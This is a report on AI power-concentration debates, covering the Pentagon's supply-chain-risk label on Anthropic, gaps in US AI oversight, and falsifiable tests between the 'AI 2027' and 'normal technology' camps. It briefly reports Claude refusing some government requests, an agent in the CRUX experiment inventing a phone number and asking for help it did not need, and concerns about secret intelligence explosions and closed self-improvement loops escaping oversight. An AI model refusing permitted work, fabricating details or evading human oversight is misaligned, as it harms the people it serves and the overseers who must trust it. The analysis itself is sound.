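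The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote switch, it trains restrictions into each new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority also pointed out that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The San Francisco record includes a less alarming example, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

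Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulation" as covering deliberate, deceptive attacks and not the open enforcement of contract terms, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

Her warning is hard to dismiss because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably make a case against any of them. This matters to people who fear that a leader might use AI to seize power, since one proposed defence is to build military systems that refuse illegal orders. A developer that trained a model to refuse such orders would be shaping what it will and won't do, which is what the majority meant by manipulation. The Pentagon says it wants only lawful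 uses and might accept refusals of plainly illegal ones. But people often disagree about whether an order is legal, and someone has to decide whose view the model will follow.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major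 cases since 2018. The case was still open then, and the label under the 2018 law kept Claude out of the military's systems, including those its contractors run.

### Who had the upper hand

Members of the centralization camp can describe this dispute as a government trying to ruin a company for refusing to help with surveillance and autonomous killing, or as a private company trying to set limits on an elected government. Both descriptions are partly right, and someone who fears concentrated power has reason to worry if either side wins completely.

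The diffusion camp can point out that neither side did. Lin struck down the measures that threatened Anthropic's whole business, the Pentagon had other suppliers, and the quarrel was public, so journalists, judges and rival companies' employees could examine it. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet it completed a record share sale in November because most of its customers have nothing to do with the Pentagon, whereas a weapons manufacturer with one buyer could not have held out so long.

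But those checks were slow and uneven. Lin's final ruling came six months after the orders. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other label while it considered the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. The Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* quotes an industry representative named Schruers, who warned of "substantial business uncertainty" for American companies. A small startup in Anthropic's position might have given in before any court ruled, and other companies could conclude that it is safer to set no limits.

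By the end of November the Pentagon had excluded the supplier that refused its terms, and Anthropic had kept its limits and its business. Ordinary Americans gained less than either side, because Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance no longer applied to a military that could not use Claude, and the company's argument that the law had not caught up with AI remained unanswered. No court had to decide how much AI surveillance is acceptable, since the lawsuits were about how the government treats its suppliers.

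### Checking companies without a federal law

The US government showed in 2026 that it can punish an AI company very quickly, but it is less able to examine one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that supplied Claude had it tested before the Pentagon used it, but Michael did not use those tests in his memo or explain why they would miss the dangers he described.

The public bodies with the most relevant expertise are evaluation institutes, chiefly the US government's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They can test an open-weight model as soon as a developer publishes it, as they did with Kimi K3. They have generally needed the developer's cooperation to see a closed model before release. The White House testing plan of August 2026 is also voluntary, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models only after the government had forced it to withdraw two of them. The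 institutes can warn the public that a model is dangerous, but their evaluations cannot by themselves keep it off the market.

In early December 2026, no binding federal law set safety standards for the most capable AI models. Congress had three major bills to regulate them before it but had passed none. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on them. Neither law lets the US federal government inspect or stop a dangerous model.

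Federal officials have therefore relied on powers such as purchasing rules, export controls and laws against sabotage of military equipment, which Congress created for other purposes. These powers let the government damage a company that has displeased it, even over contract terms, but do not require a company it favours to show anyone an unreleased model. If recursive self-improvement gives one laboratory a large hidden lead, officials could learn of it late or only because the laboratory chose to tell them.

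A regulator with the power to inspect and block models would fill that gap, but it would also give the government another way to put pressure on companies. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the law. Section 3252, for example, requires the Secretary to consult the relevant officials, state in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin set the label aside partly because of procedural errors that the Pentagon conceded. Similar requirements would make it harder for a president to turn an AI regulator against a company that had merely criticised him.

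## What each side says would change its mind

Lawmakers deciding whether to create an AI regulator have to act on a forecast, so it matters what would show that the forecast was wrong. Writers on both sides have admitted ways their own view could fail, but fewer have named a result that an outsider could check. Some of the sharpest tests of each view come from its opponents.

### Concessions about concentration

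80,000 Hours concedes that power might stay spread out if automating AI research produced only a weak feedback loop, if institutions defended themselves, or if plotters did not trust their own AI. It adds that AI may be less powerful than expected if skills such as persuasion or AI research have a low upper limit, and that governments may redistribute the gains from automation. Ordinary users may adopt less AI if they doubt that it pursues the goals they give it. More companies could compete at the frontier if developers came to rely less on expensive training and more on computing power used when the AI runs.

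80,000 Hours gives no number or date for any of these. It does not say how weak the feedback loop would have to be, or how long to wait before deciding that AI has reached its limit. A plateau would be especially hard to confirm, since the next model could always end it.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has come closer to setting a deadline. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. The reply presents this as a forecast and not as a test, but the forecast will have failed if no such loop has begun by the end of 2035.

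The team also grants that some people will resist AI for as long as they can, that factories will be slow to adopt it because they need robots and new layouts, and that AI research might stagnate because researchers all chase the same ideas. Only the last would weaken its scenario much, because the scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories themselves, the government and the military, and caution elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not slow them. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, one member, Eli Lifland, went further in a debate with Kapoor and conceded that Kapoor's slower forecast was plausible, though still much less likely than his own.

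Outsiders could test the AI Now Institute's argument by watching whether a newcomer reaches the frontier without the backing of a large technology company. xAI did so briefly in 2025, though with Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

### Concessions by Narayanan and Kapoor

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, but they gave no probabilities. In their later guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale", because the parts of their account depend on one another.

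This exception has become more prominent. In 2025 they put it in a footnote, explaining that they had hardly discussed self-improvement because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. By July 2026 it was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of machine-learning researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrived, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this.

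In his September note separating delegation from progress, Narayanan said he would worry about a fully closed loop, in which AI systems improve AI with no human involvement. He argued that people can oversee the whole process without supervising every task, as long as they are involved at enough points, but that in a closed loop the balance of control between people and machines "can break". He thinks regulators should target that kind of loop instead of setting limits on compute. This is the most useful concession on the diffusion side because an inspector could look for such a loop inside a company.

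Recursive self-improvement has already begun by Forethought's broad definition, but not by Narayanan's. Critics who say that his exception has come true will need to specify which definition they are using.

Advocates of open models have said less about what would change their minds. LeCun calls the victory of open systems inevitable, a claim that is hard to test. Lambert accepts that AI coding assistants have overturned earlier beliefs about what it takes to build these systems, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress. He argues that self-improvement loses something at each step. That argument would fail if each round of gains were larger than the last, though this test is an inference from his reasoning.

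### Tests that Narayanan accepted

Narayanan committed himself to more in an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed his claim that AI has to learn many skills through slow and costly use in the real world. Cotra proposed several results that might refute it, and Narayanan agreed that these would change his views:

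- AI companies start deferring to AI across very broad areas, letting it lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money.
- A small engineering team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- By 2025 or 2026, someone releases a general personal assistant that sends emails and books flights well enough for him to want to use it.

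He added a test of his own, which he thought would be the most convincing. Developers would have to produce, entirely or mostly in the laboratory, a practical skill such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to a client. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the dispute, proposes a similar test: the progress of a normal technology depends on lessons that people can learn only by using it.

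The *AI 2027* team replies that this supposed speed limit is a matter of data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so learning to drive does not inherently take two decades of practice. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, but the team sees no reason that should stay true. If they are right, the number of real-world examples an AI system needs to learn a new job should fall steeply, and researchers could measure that drop long before anyone built strong AGI.

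The first test on the list has been partly met. Anthropic reports that Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's AI research and development, which would have sounded like broad deference in April 2025. Narayanan's distinction between delegation and progress is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't answer the test he had accepted, which was about deference. His better defence is that leading research projects is still far from running purchasing, budgets and teams across a whole company.

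Narayanan said that if stronger AI shifted the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, he would accept that some level of capability might justify government action to slow AI development. He wanted regular contests between automated attack and defence systems to measure that balance. The American defence research agency DARPA ran one that ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, never repeated it.

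Cotra also asked about a hypothetical randomised trial in which AI enabled ordinary high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan said that some form of pause could then be justified if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause would not keep it from them if open models were competitive with the frontier. This condition is awkward for supporters of open models, because a pause can achieve less as those models become more successful.

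### The joint essay

On 12 November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the two camps' best-known writers set out what they agreed on. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that July, looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised not to find one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and wrote the essay's first draft.

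Much of the essay turns on *strong AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, by which the writers mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. They agree on five forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When AI takes over one task, people will probably move to another, and research will speed up but not dramatically.
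2. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. It could do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks. Nobody in the group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it could not reliably book a flight to Paris. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year most people will still have jobs and AI will not independently discover new science.
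5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their clearest concession in the second forecast, where they write that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade. However, they regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a model's success in the laboratory would not be enough. They also think their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

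This test may therefore give its result too late for someone worried about a seizure of power. A developer could secretly use a very capable system before the economy had adopted it, when the concession would not yet apply.

The *AI 2027* team also made a concession by publishing later dates. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. The team attributed the change partly to events and partly to a better forecasting model. The team agreed only "barely" with the shared expectation that strong AGI would not come before 2029.

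The other six agreements are about policy:

- Nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations.
- Present AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and whistleblowers need better protection.
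- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The fifth and sixth matter most to the question of power. Writers who fear that AI will concentrate power also want people to use it widely, and those who doubt an explosion will happen still want officials to look for one.

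The writers still disagree about what will happen when AI can do all of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will then accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back. The two sides also disagree about how much a benchmark score reveals. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

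### The forecasts a year later

By December 2026 the forecast about science had failed in mathematics, more than two years before its date. OpenAI's AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and other systems had settled many more open questions. Most people who read the forecast in 2025 would have taken it to rule out results like these, though it could still be defended by excluding mathematics from science or by requiring an independent discoverer to choose its own problems. The forecast may do better in fields such as medicine, where discoveries have to wait for experiments.

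Both teams made this mistake, so it does not directly favour either, but it does make their agreement less reassuring. What the optimists and pessimists about speed both expected was not a safe lower limit.

Recent evidence also counts against the expectation that AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work on its own for long. In January 2026 Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor had hundreds of AI agents build a web browser for a week without interruption. They wrote more than a million lines of code, though the browser was far from ready for ordinary use. It is harder to judge whether METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before counts as dramatic acceleration, because the essay sets no threshold.

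Other forecasts look sound. AI has reached the top of many benchmarks, most people still have jobs, and agents still make mistakes that no competent assistant would. The *AI 2027* team graded its scenario early in 2026 and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, although AI companies' revenue later overtook the scenario's figures.

### What came of the shared metrics

At the end of the joint essay, its writers said they were already working together on measures that could show, before either of their two futures arrived, which one was coming.

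The closest thing to such a measure is CRUX, a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues announced in spring 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Its 17 original members come from universities, government, industry and nonprofits and have varied expectations about AI. Narayanan is a member but none of the *AI 2027* authors is, so the project follows the spirit of the promise more than its exact terms.

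CRUX gives an agent one long, messy real-world task that no program can grade, and has people study what it did. In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help once when it should not have, because it could not find login details the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went on the work itself and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

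Both sides can find support in this. The agent dealt with an outside organisation's bureaucracy almost alone, but it made the kind of odd, basic error that the joint essay had predicted.

A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at the point on which the two teams differ most. It used "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the main question of a good but unpublished paper and the paper's own authors judge the result. In tests on two papers, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars, and the authors rejected both results. The agents proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them based on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

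Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The study came from a group with a known position in the debate, although it recruited colleagues who disagreed and published the disagreements. Narayanan himself does not rely on the result, since he thinks developers might soon overcome these weaknesses.

CRUX is better at giving early warnings than at settling the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a test that is run only once or twice cannot reliably rank models. It would be equally hard to tell from such tests whether agents had improved a little or a lot since the previous year.

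### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's most precise prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance plays a large part in such events and that good human teams already extract nearly all the available information. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, though that is harder to test ethically.

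The forecasting site Metaculus sets teams of AI programs, or bots, against professional forecasters. A negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures for the bot team:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
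| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking of people and bots, but they took only six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season.

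de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar finding from another benchmark, on which AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled people by July. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he changed his mind partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

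Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AI forecasters are already ahead of human ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders have products to sell, and those who lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because its results include every entrant's failures.

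The prediction has held so far, since a tie is not meaningful outperformance, but it is more likely to fail now than it was in 2025. A clear win for the bots over several seasons would refute it, and that could happen soon.

### A table of tests

The table restates the concessions and accepted tests so that someone could check them each year. The second column gives each one's source.

| Measure | Origin | Would favour the centralization camp | Would favour the diffusion camp | Latest value |
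|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research with no human involvement | Narayanan's concession | A laboratory closes the loop | People still set goals and check results | 0% at the highest of Anthropic's automation levels, September 2026 |
| Authority given to AI inside laboratories | Cotra's test, accepted by Narayanan | AI leads teams, buys equipment and moves large sums | AI works on what people assign | Claude leads over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
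| Strength of the feedback loop | 80,000 Hours' concession | Each round of improvement speeds up the next | Gains shrink from round to round | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, but no public measure of whether gains are growing |
| Lead over rivals, including unreleased models | 80,000 Hours' concession | One developer's lead keeps growing | Rivals keep pace | No public measure |
| Reliable general assistant | Cotra's test, accepted by Narayanan | It works without special preparation | Each use needs its own product | App published with one needless request for help and one invented phone number, spring 2026 |
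| Forecasting | Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction | Bots clearly beat trained teams | Teams stay level or ahead | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, a tie |
| Strong AGI in use by about 2035 | Joint essay | It arrives | It does not | Not built; median forecasts of 2030 to 2035 |
| Source of government revenue | Drago and Laine's indicator | AI companies replace ordinary taxpayers | Governments still depend on workers | Corporate taxes 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country, 2022 |

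Narayanan says the top level on Anthropic's scale appears to mean that AI does individual tasks with full autonomy. This is a lower bar than a closed research loop, so a rise from zero would be a warning but not yet the event he fears.

Most of these measures show how fast AI is advancing, and fast progress does not by itself mean that one laboratory is increasing its lead. The fourth row measures concentration most directly, but no figure for it is public. A regulator could fill it by collecting internal test results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same benchmarks, in confidence if necessary. This would fit the joint essay's call for more disclosure and auditing.

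### Results that would move neither side

A result should change someone's mind only if the two views made different predictions about it. The standard rule for this, Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if view A is true ÷ chance of the result if view B is true)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone thinks view A is a third as likely as view B. If a closed research loop by 2030 has a 60% chance under A and a 10% chance under B, seeing one by then would multiply the odds of A by six, making A twice as likely as B. A result with a 70% chance under both views would not change the odds.

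A steady lag between open and closed models is close to the second case. *AI 2027* predicts the dramatic change only when AI automates research, so a lag of a few months before then fits its forecast. Even a steady lag might not be reassuring once progress was faster. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the lag either, because they think AI's effects depend on how people deploy it. The lag matters more to those who, like LeCun, predict that capability will spread. If it grew to several years, that would be strong evidence against their forecast.

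Impressive new models are weak evidence for either view. After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay and told their new readers that the disappointment was a bad reason to agree with them. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough should not count against them. This is consistent, but it means that no laboratory result short of self-improvement can do much to refute their central claim.

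Adoption figures ought to separate the two views better, since one predicts slow diffusion and the other expects the most eager users to set the pace, but each side cites a different figure. The *AI 2027* team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Until researchers agree to record how often doctors use AI, for which decisions, and whether it changes the treatment, both sides will be able to conclude from the same profession that they were right.
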